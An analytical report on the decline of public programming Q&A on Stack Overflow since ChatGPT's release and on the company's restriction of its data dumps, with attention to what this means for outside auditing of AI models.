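# The closing of public technical knowledge and its effects on AI oversight

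## What the public technical record is and who relies on it

The technical knowledge commons is the stock of technical questions, answers, code and discussion that anyone may read and, under an open licence, copy and reuse. Programmers wrote much of it on public question-and-answer sites, where one user posts a problem and others answer, edit and vote. Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, became the most popular of these sites among software developers. Developers copied code from its posts into their own projects, researchers studied the posts to learn how people write software, and AI companies trained models on them. The commons has come under pressure in the 2020s because programmers now ask AI models many of their questions in private chats, and because platforms have started to decide who may download the posts they already hold.

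### One answer from 2010

In 2010, someone asked on Stack Overflow how to convert a number of bytes into a readable size in Java, so that 1024 would appear as "1 Kb". An existing answer used a loop that tried each unit until one fitted. Andreas Lundblad, a programmer, realized that logarithms could pick the right unit without a loop, and he posted a short function that used them. *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (Lundblad, 2019) describes what happened to that function afterwards.

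A later reader learns from the question what a working programmer did not know in 2010, in that person's own words. The answers, 22 of them by late 2019, are all on one page, so the reader can compare the loop with the logarithm and with later answers. The votes are a rough count of how many people found an answer useful, but they don't show that it is correct. By 2018 Lundblad's answer had over a thousand upvotes and hundreds of thousands of views, but it had a bug. Given 999,999 bytes, the function returns "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". When Lundblad checked the other answers, he found the same bug, or a variation of it, in every one.

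An early version of the answer mixed up the 1000-byte and 1024-byte systems, and a quick edit corrected it. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, by Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, explains that Stack Overflow stores each version of a post with its date, its author and sometimes a reason for the change, but the web page displays only the latest. The paper describes an answer from August 2009 whose code, last changed in February 2011, could let an attacker read confidential data. A commenter pointed this out almost ten years later, and the code was fixed on 19 March 2021. The unsafe version had been in Apache Lucene-Solr, a popular open-source search project, since January 2012. Someone reading the page today sees the corrected code and has to open the history to learn that the advice was unsafe for a decade. Such late fixes are probably not typical, since *SOTorrent*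 (Baltes and Dumani, 2018) found that most edits are small and come soon after posting.

Dates and names help to settle who copied from whom. For *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* (2018), Sebastian Baltes, then a doctoral student, matched code from Stack Overflow against public projects and found that Lundblad's function was the most copied snippet. The function also appeared without credit in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, so Baltes asked the OpenJDK developers in which direction the code had been copied. A former colleague of Lundblad's replied that Lundblad had worked at Oracle, the company behind Java, when the code appeared there, which would have made the copying harmless. Lundblad told Baltes that he had not yet joined Oracle at the time and had not contributed the patch, and the developers removed the code.

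Posts on Stack Overflow carry a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA) licence. Anyone may copy and adapt the text or code, even for profit, if they credit the author and release whatever they build from it under the same or similar terms. A developer who copies a non-trivial piece of code and ignores those conditions loses the licence and may be infringing copyright, as *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* points out. The date of a post also matters, because the licence has gone through several versions. On the network's discussion sites, *Timeline for Data-dump for ServerFault?* (2009), the event log of a question by the user dbr, lists version 2.5, while *Timeline for A New Code License*, the log of another post, lists version 3.0.

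### How outsiders got hold of it

Most people read the record on the web, usually one page at a time. Those who wanted many posts at once had better options, chiefly the data dump, a file of all the public posts on a site. Stack Overflow released its first dump in June 2009, after a volunteer helped check that it contained only what was already visible on the site (Stack Overflow, 2009). The company planned a new dump every two months and for a while released one a month. *Creative Commons Data Dump Jan '11* (Stack Overflow, 2011) announced a move to one every three months because the work was considerable. By then the file had passed 3 gigabytes. When the first host closed, the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, took over hosting the dumps. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* lists each dump's contents: posts, users, votes,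 comments, badges, links between posts, and the full edit history.

The same announcement describes two lighter ways to access the data. The Stack Exchange Data Explorer was a public web tool where visitors could run database queries on a copy of the data that the company refreshed weekly. The API (application programming interface) was the official way for software to request posts, and it returned the current version of each post.

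Two further routes required only that the company have a working website. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) lists Common Crawl, a large public collection of crawled pages, among the shared sources that AI companies use for their training corpora, the bodies of text from which models learn. Site owners can list in a file named robots.txt which crawlers may visit, but this works only if the people who run the crawler choose to respect it. Web archives also crawl, but they keep dated copies so that readers can look up how a page used to be. Lundblad took his picture of the 2010 question from one of them, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

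For research, the dump mattered most because two people with the same file can run the same analysis and should get the same result. That is hard to arrange with a live site that changes by the minute. In *SOTorrent*, Baltes, Treude and Diehl (2018) used the June 2018 dump, which contained 40.6 million questions and answers, to rebuild the history of every block of text and code in it, covering 63.9 million post versions. They also found about 6 million links to Stack Overflow posts in 436,615 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. The dataset included Lundblad's answer and a list of the files that cited it, some of them in well-known Apache projects. Jallow and colleagues later used a newer release of the dataset to find 2,109 projects that contained outdated code from Stack Overflow.

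### Why the company gave the data away

Stack Overflow's founders, Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky, complained that programming knowledge was hard to get at. Atwood's Coding Horror post *Stack Overflow* reprints the original vision statement, which describes good information as "trapped in forums", buried in online help or hidden in books that nobody buys. When the company released its first data dump, it explained that users had given their answers freely and it was "happy to return the favor". Stack Overflow's *Introducing Stack Exchange Data Explorer* went further, stating that everything on the network "belongs to everyone" and calling the licence "our contract with the community". When Spolsky opened the network to sites on other subjects, his Joel on Software post *Stack Exchange 2.0* (2010) promised that their content would be publicly owned "instead of being owned by individuals or businesses".

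This was also partly self-interested, or at least didn't conflict with the site's interests. Anyone who republished posts had to name the authors and link to the original pages with ordinary hyperlinks that search engines could follow, so copies that followed these rules advertised the site.

The promises had a gap that mattered little at the time. CC BY-SA covers what people may do with a post once they have it, but it does not require the company to release forty million posts in a convenient file every three months. The dumps depended on the company's stated plans and goodwill, and in 2009 the company said only that it would keep sharing the latest file as long as it could, "ideally permanently". Atwood seems to have seen the licence as a broader commitment. In 2023, after the company had stopped the dump and then agreed under protest to bring it back, he wrote that Creative Commons was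 part of the contract with the community and "should never be broken" (comment reproduced in *The data dump diversion*, 2023).

### Commons and enclosure

The word enclosure comes from English farming. Villagers once had rights to graze animals and gather firewood on common land, but between roughly 1600 and 1800 landowners brought most of that land under private ownership and marked it off with hedges and ditches. *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (Boyle, 2003) applied the term to ideas, because copyrights and patents had spread over material that used to be free for anyone. Enclosure, in general, turns a resource that was open to all into one whose owner decides who gets access and on what terms. The technical record is an unusual case because the owner of a website can block bulk copying without changing the open licence.

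Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, define a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is open to social dilemmas, situations in which what suits each person harms the group. They sort goods by two properties: whether one person's use leaves less for others, and how hard it is to keep people out. A fishery loses fish with every catch. Useful knowledge loses nothing, and they put it in the same box as sunsets. Journal subscriptions go in another box, since reading an article does not use it up either but a publisher can easily shut out those who have not paid. Enclosing a question-and-answer site moves its posts from the first of those boxes to the second. (The servers are a different matter. A crawler that requests millions of pages does take capacity from other visitors, even though the text survives untouched.)

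Reading an answer about byte counts does not use it up, so overuse is not the danger here as it is in the "tragedy of the commons", the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 picture of herders who ruin a shared pasture by putting too many cattle on it. The supply of contributions can still fail. Hess and Ostrom list "nonsustainability" among the typical threats to a knowledge commons, along with enclosure and pollution, and they describe free riding, where people take the benefit and leave the upkeep to others. A site can support a very large number of silent readers as long as enough people still write, correct and vote.

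It is easy to underestimate how much upkeep old posts need. In the 43 projects where Jallow and colleagues found unsafe code from Stack Overflow, an average of 1,060 days passed between a developer adding the code and someone posting a security warning on the site. It took another 296 days for someone to fix the post. If the commenters had left the site before then, the faulty posts would still have been there for developers to copy. A complete archive of a site that people have left is worth having, but it goes out of date, and errors that nobody found while the site was active are likely to remain in it unnoticed.

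Williams, by contrast, counts AI companies' own use of public text as part of a new enclosure, arguing that it turns shared work into private wealth and floods the commons with low-quality machine-written material. The complaint about who profits has force, but the argument is less clear about access, since a post stays available after a company copies it. Other readers are harmed only if contributors then give up, bad text crowds out good, or the site's owner restricts access in response.

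### Diversion and restriction

This report calls two of those steps diversion and restriction. In diversion, people stop posting even though access is still open. A programmer with the byte-count problem today may well ask an AI model and get working code within seconds. Nobody else sees the question, so nobody offers a different answer or reports nine years later that the code gives the wrong result for 999,999. In restriction, existing posts become harder to obtain. The 2010 page is still online, but a researcher who wants the whole collection has to register, accept new terms or pay, or finds that the site blocks crawlers.

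People confuse restriction with diversion because the two can look the same in the data. A training corpus might contain little new programming discussion because platforms blocked the collector's crawler or because programmers wrote less. The remedies differ, though, because reopening a platform's data dump restores everything it withheld but can't recover questions that nobody posted. A fairly small number of platform managers are responsible for restriction, while diversion results from the habits of millions of users who have each found something quicker.

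Hess and Ostrom's account of enclosure is loose enough to cover information that "will never be available in our lifetimes" as well as information that somebody has withdrawn. There is a case for that wider usage, because the kinds of questions programmers used to post in public still exist in AI providers' interaction logs, the records of what users ask and what the models reply, which outsiders normally cannot see. But those exchanges were never in the commons, so the term "enclosure" is better kept for restriction, where an owner takes information out of it.

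The fall in questions and the restriction of data dumps can also reinforce each other. A site that loses visitors has more reason to sell access to its archive, and contributors who dislike the sale have another reason to leave. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the evidence for each development is separate.

### Who relies on the record

AI oversight here means the checks that researchers, auditors, regulators and journalists make on how companies build AI models and how the models behave. Much of this work needs a public basis for comparison that the developer does not control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the health of shared benchmarks, documentation and open software tools a "precondition" for holding the rest of an AI system to account. This is more an argument about institutions than a measured result, and open text alone does not make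 a model auditable. Still, it is hard to see how an outsider could check a claim about what a model learned without some access to the kind of material it learned from.

Researchers use the record to study what programmers struggle with, how bad code spreads, and what changed once AI tools arrived. Auditors use it as dated, independent material for testing models, for example by checking whether a test question was public before a model was trained. It also provides training data for future models in the form of worked problems that people have debated and corrected, including problems with software that did not exist when current models were trained.

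The old routes served all of these users in the same way, so a student in Trier and a company building a commercial model could download the same file from the same address. Barriers that platforms put up against AI companies therefore tend to block other users too. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) warns that many anti-crawling measures are too crude to distinguish between purposes and may shut out scientists, web archives and cultural heritage institutions along with the firms.

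## How far public questions have fallen, and which ones disappeared

Programmers posted 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took these figures and those for several months in between from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, the company's public query tool.

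| Month | New questions | Average monthly change since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT came out on the 30th) | 109,120 | −0.6% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −7% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −11% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −15% |

The last column gives the constant monthly rate that would produce each fall. In the 104 months from March 2014 to November 2022, the count shrank to 52.7% of its starting value, a compound loss of about 0.6% a month. In the 46 months from November 2022 to September 2026, it shrank to 0.9% of its November 2022 value, a loss of about 10% a month. The number of questions halves in a little over nine years at the older rate and in under seven months at the newer one.

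Yearly totals show a faster decline after 2020 that the table doesn't show. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, lists more than two million questions a year from 2013 to 2017, a small pandemic rise to 1,855,259 in 2020, and a drop to 1,336,266 in 2022. That drop averages about 1.4% a month, more than twice the long-run average, and nearly all of it came before ChatGPT. The total for 2023 was 788,512. It roughly halved the next year, to 398,648, and was down to 108,981 by 2025. People asked 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026, about as many as in two days of 2016.

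The fall may have paused in the late summer of 2026. Cornelißen gives 1,019 questions for August, 969 for September and 808 for the first 24 days of October, a rate that would give about 1,040 for the full month. It is too early to say the fall has ended. PPC Land noticed a similar pause in July, when the count rose from 1,076 in June to 1,442. But in the figures Cornelißen took from the same tool in late October, the count fell from 1,705 in June to 1,175 in July.

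### Why published figures disagree

Sources give at least four different figures for the July 2026 question count. PPC Land reported 1,442 in early August, and Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported 1,304 in mid-August. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* (2026), a programmer's blog post that cites the API, gives 1,346, and Cornelißen gives 1,175.

Deletion probably explains most of the spread. The Data Explorer holds only posts that still exist, so a month's count falls whenever users or moderators delete a question from that month. New months lose far more this way than old ones. Between PPC Land's query in August and Cornelißen's in October, March 2014 lost 35 questions out of 207,204, while July 2026 lost 267 out of 1,442, almost a fifth. The count for a month that has just ended is therefore higher than it will be later. PPC Land points out that moderators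 and users have had years to delete questions from 2014, so people originally posted more than 207,000 that March, and the real decline is likely to be a bit steeper than the published one.

Deletion can't explain all of the differences, because it can only lower a count. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions and PPC Land later found 3,314, which is consistent with deletion, but Cornelißen's count, made in October, is 4,166. The count for June 2026 also rose, from 1,076 to 1,705. Moderators may have restored some posts, or the queries may have differed. Neither PPC Land nor Cornelißen explains the increases. The trend is the same in both sets of counts, since even the highest December figure is less than 4% of the count for November 2022.

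A much larger error comes from treating a month that has just started as a full month. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026), published on 5 January, put the monthly volume at "about 300", and many people repeated the figure. PPC Land counted 2,910 questions for the whole of January, or 94 a day, so the 300 was roughly three days of questions.

### How much of the early fall ChatGPT caused

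Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute all later changes to ChatGPT. Economists often address this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that estimates what would have happened anyway from similar places that the change did not affect.

Suppose site A gets 100 posts a week before a new tool comes out and 60 a week afterwards. Site B, whose users can't get the tool, goes from 50 posts a week to 40, a 20% drop. Without the tool, A would presumably also have dropped by 20%, to 80 posts. Its actual 60 posts are 25% fewer than that, so the tool's estimated effect is a 25% drop, smaller than A's total drop of 40%.

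The estimate is right only if A and B would have moved in parallel without the tool. It is too small if some of B's users get the tool anyway, because B's posts then fall too. If B would have had 45 posts without those users getting the tool, A would have had 90 without it, and the tool removed a third of A's posts.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) applied this method to Stack Overflow, using four comparison sites chosen because ChatGPT had barely affected them. Two were programming sites for people who could not officially use ChatGPT: the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site. The other two were Mathematics and MathOverflow, which take university-level and research-level mathematics questions. The free version of ChatGPT was bad at these in early 2023.

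They then compared weekly posts (questions and answers together) from January 2022 to the end of May 2023. Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 posts a week to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Relative to the other four sites, the fall averaged 15% over the period and had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. (Their 2023 preprint had put the average at 16%.) The estimated fall for questions alone was 10%, but the margin of error included zero, so the early evidence is stronger for total posts than for questions, which most later headlines are about.

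The comparison sites are imperfect. People in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and some mathematicians surely tried it too. Any resulting drop in activity on those sites would make the estimate too low. Posts on Stack Overflow that people had secretly written with ChatGPT would have the same effect, since they count as activity, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound. A more serious worry is that Stack Overflow was already declining faster than the other sites, in which case the estimate would wrongly attribute part of that older decline to ChatGPT. They tested for this by giving each site its own trend, and by leaving out the Russian and Chinese sites, and the result held up both times.

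Nobody can simply rerun this comparison on newer data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided against extending the analysis because by 2024 good models were available in Russia and China and had become much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer showed how activity would change without AI.

Burtch, Lee and Chen, in a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, studied the same event with a synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial comparison series when no single real one is suitable. Using data from October 2021 to March 2023, they found that posting on Stack Overflow dropped by roughly 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release. They found no evidence of a decline in developer communities on Reddit. Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025), a summary of the paper, attributes this to "social fabric", because people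 go to Reddit partly for company, and ChatGPT is a weaker substitute for that than for a quick answer.

The contrast with Reddit suggests that programmers did not simply lose interest in talking about code online, since Reddit should then have declined as well. Both studies' estimates of the size of the fall are now out of date. They found falls of 15% to 25% in the first months, but by September 2026 the monthly count of questions was 99% below its November 2022 level.

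### Rival explanations for the decline

Stack Overflow had been losing questions for years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't be the only cause. Moderation is often blamed. According to *Stack overflow is almost dead*, an article in the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, moderators started closing questions faster and removing "low quality" ones more efficiently in 2014. The writer stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation.

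This explanation fits the slow decline well, but it fits the collapse after 2022 less well, because moderation was strict for most of a decade while people still asked well over a million questions a year. The two causes probably work together. Newcomers who disliked how they were treated had few other places to get an answer in 2016, but by 2024 they could ask a chatbot without the risk of having their question closed as a duplicate.

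Saturation is a second possible explanation for the decline. The site holds about 24 million questions, and someone who wants to know how to reverse a list in Python will find that somebody asked years ago. Saturation should cause a gradual fall, mostly in basic questions about popular tools. AI should reduce the same kind of question, so the types of questions that disappeared aren't enough to distinguish the two causes, but the timing helps. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that questions moved away from the most common topics after ChatGPT's release, while the same analysis of 2019 to 2022 found no similar shift. If saturation were the main reason, the shift should have shown up in the earlier years too.

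People also moved elsewhere. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points to the chat services Discord and Telegram and to video. Others left after a quarrel with the company. Moderators and contributors went on strike in 2023 over its policy on AI-written posts. *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* (2025) traces the conflict to much older grievances and follows contributors who left for the community-run question-and-answer sites Codidact and TopAnswers. Where people went matters for the commons because questions on Codidact are still public, while those on Discord servers are usually out of reach of search engines and archives.

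Poleg, whose page *Questions Humans Still Ask* tracks the monthly count, treats the strike and the later policy changes as separate breaks in the series and warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI. That is fair, but a rough calculation shows how much the older causes leave unexplained. If questions had kept falling by 1.4% a month after November 2022, as they had over the previous two years, programmers would have asked about 58,000 in September 2026, but they asked only 969. The strike was over by August 2023, and the decline was faster in 2025 and 2026 than in the year after the strike ended. AI is by far the most likely main cause, though no study has a clean comparison for the years in which most of the fall took place.

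### The company's answer

On 29 October 2026 Stack Overflow published a reply titled *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated* (quoted in Slashdot, 2026). In it, the company's senior vice president of community writes that predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". Developers may now get an answer in their code editor from an AI assistant that learned it from Stack Overflow. The reply describes newer products, including Stack Overflow for Agents, a test service where AI agents share and check solutions, and a product that organizes companies' internal knowledge. The chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had already argued in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) that "Stack is far from dead".

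Part of the reply rests on the company's yearly survey of developers, which drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 83% of those who answered the question look for answers with a search engine and 70% ask an AI. The company also reports that 64% visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% visit more to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than the year before. The survey may well make the site look more popular than it is. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noted that the 2023 edition recruited people through Stack Overflow and related sites, so anyone who had stopped using them was less likely to take part.

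The company is right that fewer questions doesn't mean fewer readers, and the monthly counts don't show how many people still use the old answers. But the passages Slashdot quotes from its reply include no figures for new questions, and the answers programmers get through an AI assistant still depend on someone having written them down. The company also says developers report asking more advanced questions. These do make up a larger share of the questions on the site, but that is easy to misread.

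### Which questions went first

Han and colleagues studied what people ask as well as how much they ask. Their data runs from November 2020 to November 2025, covering the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after. The main set contained 662,894 questions about Python, the site's most common programming language in those years, and a larger set contained 2,272,334 questions about 30 programming languages.

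To measure difficulty, four trained people sorted 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. All four agreed on 124, which the team used to check a language model. The model then sorted a random sample of 54,600 Python questions, 30 for each day of the study. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to about 6.7% three years after its release. Intermediate questions fell from an average of 53.3% to about 35.1%, and advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

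So most Python questions on the site are now hard, but the total has shrunk so much that this doesn't mean people ask more hard questions than before. The table below applies the Python shares to Cornelißen's totals for the whole site. It is only a rough guide, since other languages may have a different mix of easy and hard questions.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Questions in November 2022 | Questions in December 2025 | Fall in number |
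| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | about 36,600 | about 280 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | about 58,200 | about 1,460 | 97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | about 16,400 | about 2,240 | 86% |

Advanced questions more than tripled their share and still fell by about 86% in number. Basic ones almost vanished. (The published shares don't add up to exactly 100% in either period, so the last digits mean little.)

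The difficulty labels may be unreliable. The four annotators agreed on fewer than four questions in ten, which suggests that intermediate and advanced questions are hard to tell apart, and the team checked its model only against the clear cases. Han and colleagues got similar results with a different model. They also measured cyclomatic complexity, which requires no judgement because it counts the branches and loops in a piece of code. Across the 13 languages with enough code to compare, complexity ended up about 4.9% above its earlier trend, a change in the same direction but small compared with the jump in advanced questions. It seems safe to accept that questions shifted away from easy ones, though the exact size of the shift depends on how the difficulty levels are defined.

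Han and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on how much material a topic already had. AI models usually do better on subjects that their training data covers well, so the number of old Stack Overflow questions on a topic roughly indicates how well ChatGPT could handle it. They compared the most-used fifth of tags, the labels that users attach to questions, with the least-used fifth. Among the common tags, the share of basic questions fell 0.13 percentage points a week faster after ChatGPT than before, and the share of intermediate questions fell 0.14 points faster. Advanced questions gained 0.26 points a week. Among the rare tags, advanced questions gained almost as much, 0.24 points, but the changes for the easier levels were not statistically significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the decline in easy questions is concentrated almost entirely in topics with plenty of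 data.

The estimates for rare tags, however, were −0.11 and −0.09 points a week, not far from the −0.13 and −0.14 for common tags. Rare tags account for only about 0.2% of all tag use, and with so few questions, even a real decline might not be statistically significant. Easy questions may have disappeared at a similar pace in both groups, with the study able to detect the decline only in common tags, where there were enough questions.

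The evidence comparing languages is stronger. By the end of the study, the number of questions across all 30 languages was about 80% below what the earlier trend predicted, and questions generally declined faster in languages with more old ones. Python questions, for example, fell more than Prolog or Fortran questions. The size of a language's archive accounts for only about a quarter of the differences in decline between languages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found much the same pattern in the first six months, using the number of GitHub projects in each language to measure available data.

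Both studies also found exceptions to the trend. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on graphics cards, rose slightly after ChatGPT's release, though not significantly. The share of questions tagged for OpenAI's API rose from 0.008% to 0.150%. Many programmers had only just taken up these subjects, and the models of the time had been trained on little or nothing about some of the tools.

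### Who stopped contributing

An archive also needs people who answer questions, and the evidence about them conflicts. Kenny Ching, a business researcher at the University of Auckland, tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), he found that users with high reputation, a score earned from others' votes on their posts, were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, and that generative AI appeared to be speeding up their exit. TechRadar's *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) covers the same study.

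In the first six months, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not find that the best contributors left first, which would have made the site's loss greater than the totals suggest. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 15% among people with more than 100 earlier posts and by more than a fifth among those with between 1 and 100. Experienced users cut back mainly on answers, which complicates any study of experts who leave. People who mostly answer have less to do when fewer people ask, so a fall in their activity may be a result of the missing questions and not a separate loss. A high reputation score also differs from a high number of posts, and Ching's 17 months gave people more time to give up than the half-year that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied.

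An August 2026 preprint by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University, which SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes in detail, studies newcomers on seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. Stack Overflow belongs to the same network but was not among the seven. Du and colleagues grouped the sites by how easily someone can write down each site's knowledge in a form that a machine could reproduce and a user could check: Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, which rely mostly on code; Statistics, Physics and Chemistry, which use formulas; and Cooking and Travel, which depend more on experience. All seven have the same software and reputation system. The researchers then used difference-in-differences, assuming that ChatGPT would affect the code-heavy sites most.

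On the two code-heavy sites, the share of newcomers still active a year after they arrived fell from 11.5% to 6.0% after ChatGPT's release. It fell from 12.7% to 9.7% on the formula-heavy sites and from 6.9% to 5.1% on the cooking and travel sites. The abstract's claim that newcomer retention "falls by nearly half" is therefore true only of the code-heavy sites. Even there, some of the loss would probably have happened anyway, since retention also fell by 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points on the other sites. The drop on the code-heavy sites was 5.5 points, which is 2.5 to 3.7 points larger.

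Du and colleagues describe a gradient in which sites lose more newcomers the easier it is to write down what their users know. The gradient appears when the losses are measured in percentage points. Relative to their initial retention, however, the formula-heavy sites lost 24% and the cooking and travel sites lost 26%, so the gradient disappears between those two groups. The remaining contrast is between two sites about code and data and five about other subjects, which is fairly weak evidence for a general rule.

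Retention among regular users of the code-heavy sites, those with ten or more recorded interactions, fell slightly from 57.7% to 54.1%, a change that was not statistically significant. The group still shrank because too few newcomers replaced those who left. Overall activity on these sites fell by around 80% from its 2020 peak. On the Data Science site, the connected core of users who regularly interacted with one another shrank from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024. Some of the decline must predate ChatGPT, since activity peaked before its release.

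These findings may help explain an older disagreement about new users on Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp drop in their posts, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posts fell by only about 8% relative to the comparison sites, much less than posts by people who had posted between one and ten times before. If people still ask a first question but don't return to ask a second, posts by people with a few earlier posts will fall quickly while first-time posts stay steady for a while. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which AI seemed to affect who returned more than who first arrived. This doesn't explain why Burtch and colleagues got a different result from much the same months, and nobody seems to have resolved that difference.

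### The case that little of value has gone

The decline in public questions may also have benefits. Many basic questions repeated older ones or were answered in the manual, and moderators had spent years trying to keep them out. If AI now answers those in private, the people who still answer publicly can spend their time on unsolved problems, and the average new post should be more useful to read. The shift that Han and colleagues found is consistent with this argument.

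There is less evidence on quality. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at the votes that posts received in their first five weeks and found almost no change after ChatGPT's release. The share of good questions rose slightly, mostly replacing neutral ones, while the share of bad questions stayed flat. They also cite an estimate that duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, so the site had fewer duplicates to lose than its reputation suggests. However, their data stop in May 2023, before most of the shift towards harder questions, and nobody has published the same test for 2025 or 2026.

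On the seven sites that Du and colleagues studied, the median wait for a first answer grew by two to five hours after generative AI arrived. Fewer posts should leave experts more time for each one, unless experts leave too, but there is no sign of that extra time on these sites. AI may not be the reason for the longer waits, since they grew on the cooking and travel sites as well, and harder questions naturally take longer to answer.

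Even with the higher average, about six in seven advanced questions have disappeared, by the rough figures above. Easy questions can also be new. For example, how to install a library released in 2026 is a basic question, but the older archive doesn't contain the answer.

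## How platforms gate data dumps and APIs

Stack Exchange, the network of about 180 question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, used to put its public posts on the Internet Archive, where anyone could download the whole collection with one command. Since July 2024, people have had to log in, download each site separately and promise not to train a language model on the files. Reddit and X (then called Twitter) had started charging for their APIs the year before. These changes affect people who need millions of posts at once, or exactly the same posts somebody else used, but not people reading a single Stack Overflow answer.

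### The missing dump of June 2023

On 28 March 2023 Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, told a database engineer to switch off the job that uploaded the site's data dump to the Internet Archive. The engineer, who posts as AMtwo, later published part of their conversation. Chandrasekar asked how long it would take to turn the upload back on, and whether the company knew who was downloading the files. The company didn't know, because the Internet Archive doesn't ask visitors to log in. AMtwo warned him that users would notice a missing dump and suggested telling the community team first. In May the company laid off 58 people, including AMtwo, and nobody told users that the upload had been switched off.

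Users noticed on 7 June that Stack Overflow had stopped publishing its data dump. Jody Bailey, the chief technology officer, then explained that the company had halted it "until we could put guardrails in place" to stop firms that build language models from misusing the data. Moderators were already on strike over AI-written posts, and DevClass (2023) reported that they added the return of the dump to their demands. The company's engineers also helped to reverse the decision, according to *The data dump diversion*, which relies on a source inside the company. On 13 June Philippe Beaudette, the vice president of community, promised to bring the dump back, and the last file was uploaded three days later.

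Beaudette said the company never meant the stop to be permanent. AMtwo believes Chandrasekar hoped to get rid of the dump altogether. The published conversation fits Beaudette's version slightly better, since Chandrasekar asked to disable the upload "for now" and wanted to know how to restore it, but he set no date for restoring it.

Researchers lost less than two weeks. The larger problem was that one executive could end the releases without telling anyone. Joel Spolsky, a co-founder, had once described the dumps on the company's podcast as insurance against a later owner ruining the site. Anyone could use the latest download to start a clean copy elsewhere, but this works only if that download is recent.

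### A login and a pledge

Beaudette also promised in 2023 that the company had "no intention of restricting/charging community members or other responsible users". He announced a survey about what people wanted from the API and the dumps, but according to AMtwo, the survey that went out covered only the API.

On 12 July 2024 Stack Exchange announced that it would stop sending data dumps to the Internet Archive and offer them on its own sites. According to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024), the last release under the old arrangement, in April 2024, had no conditions beyond the open licence. Users now download each site's file from that site's settings page after ticking a box. According to Stack Exchange's help page, they tick it to affirm that they don't intend to use the file for training language models, and a new file is released each quarter.

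The company softened the terms after users objected. A screenshot they discussed on 13 July included the condition "I will not transfer it to others without permission from Stack Overflow", which would have ended public copies. Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* preserves part of that discussion. Under the later, narrower terms, which Archive Team's *Stack Exchange* reproduces, the user accepts the file for personal use and "for projects that do not include training a large language model". Anyone who passes it on for such training may lose access to future dumps.

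The first effect on researchers was that complete data became harder to collect. A single command used to fetch everything, but the new system had no button for downloading the whole network. In a comment on Stack Exchange's *Data Dumps* (2024), one user put the work at 920 clicks, which is plausible because there are about 183 downloads at roughly five clicks each. A historian of one programming language needs only the Stack Overflow file and loses a few minutes, but someone who compares newcomers across the network has to repeat the process for every site and may be tempted to leave some out.

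The downloads are hard to automate. *Stack Exchange data dump downloader and transformer*, by LunarWatcher, offers a free program that opens a browser and works through the sites, but a person still has to solve the CAPTCHAs. In some countries the CAPTCHA reappears after a correct answer. LunarWatcher confirmed this for Singapore and found that connections through Norway and Switzerland worked. LunarWatcher is openly hostile to Stack Exchange, so claims about the company's motives warrant caution, but anyone can test the technical claims.

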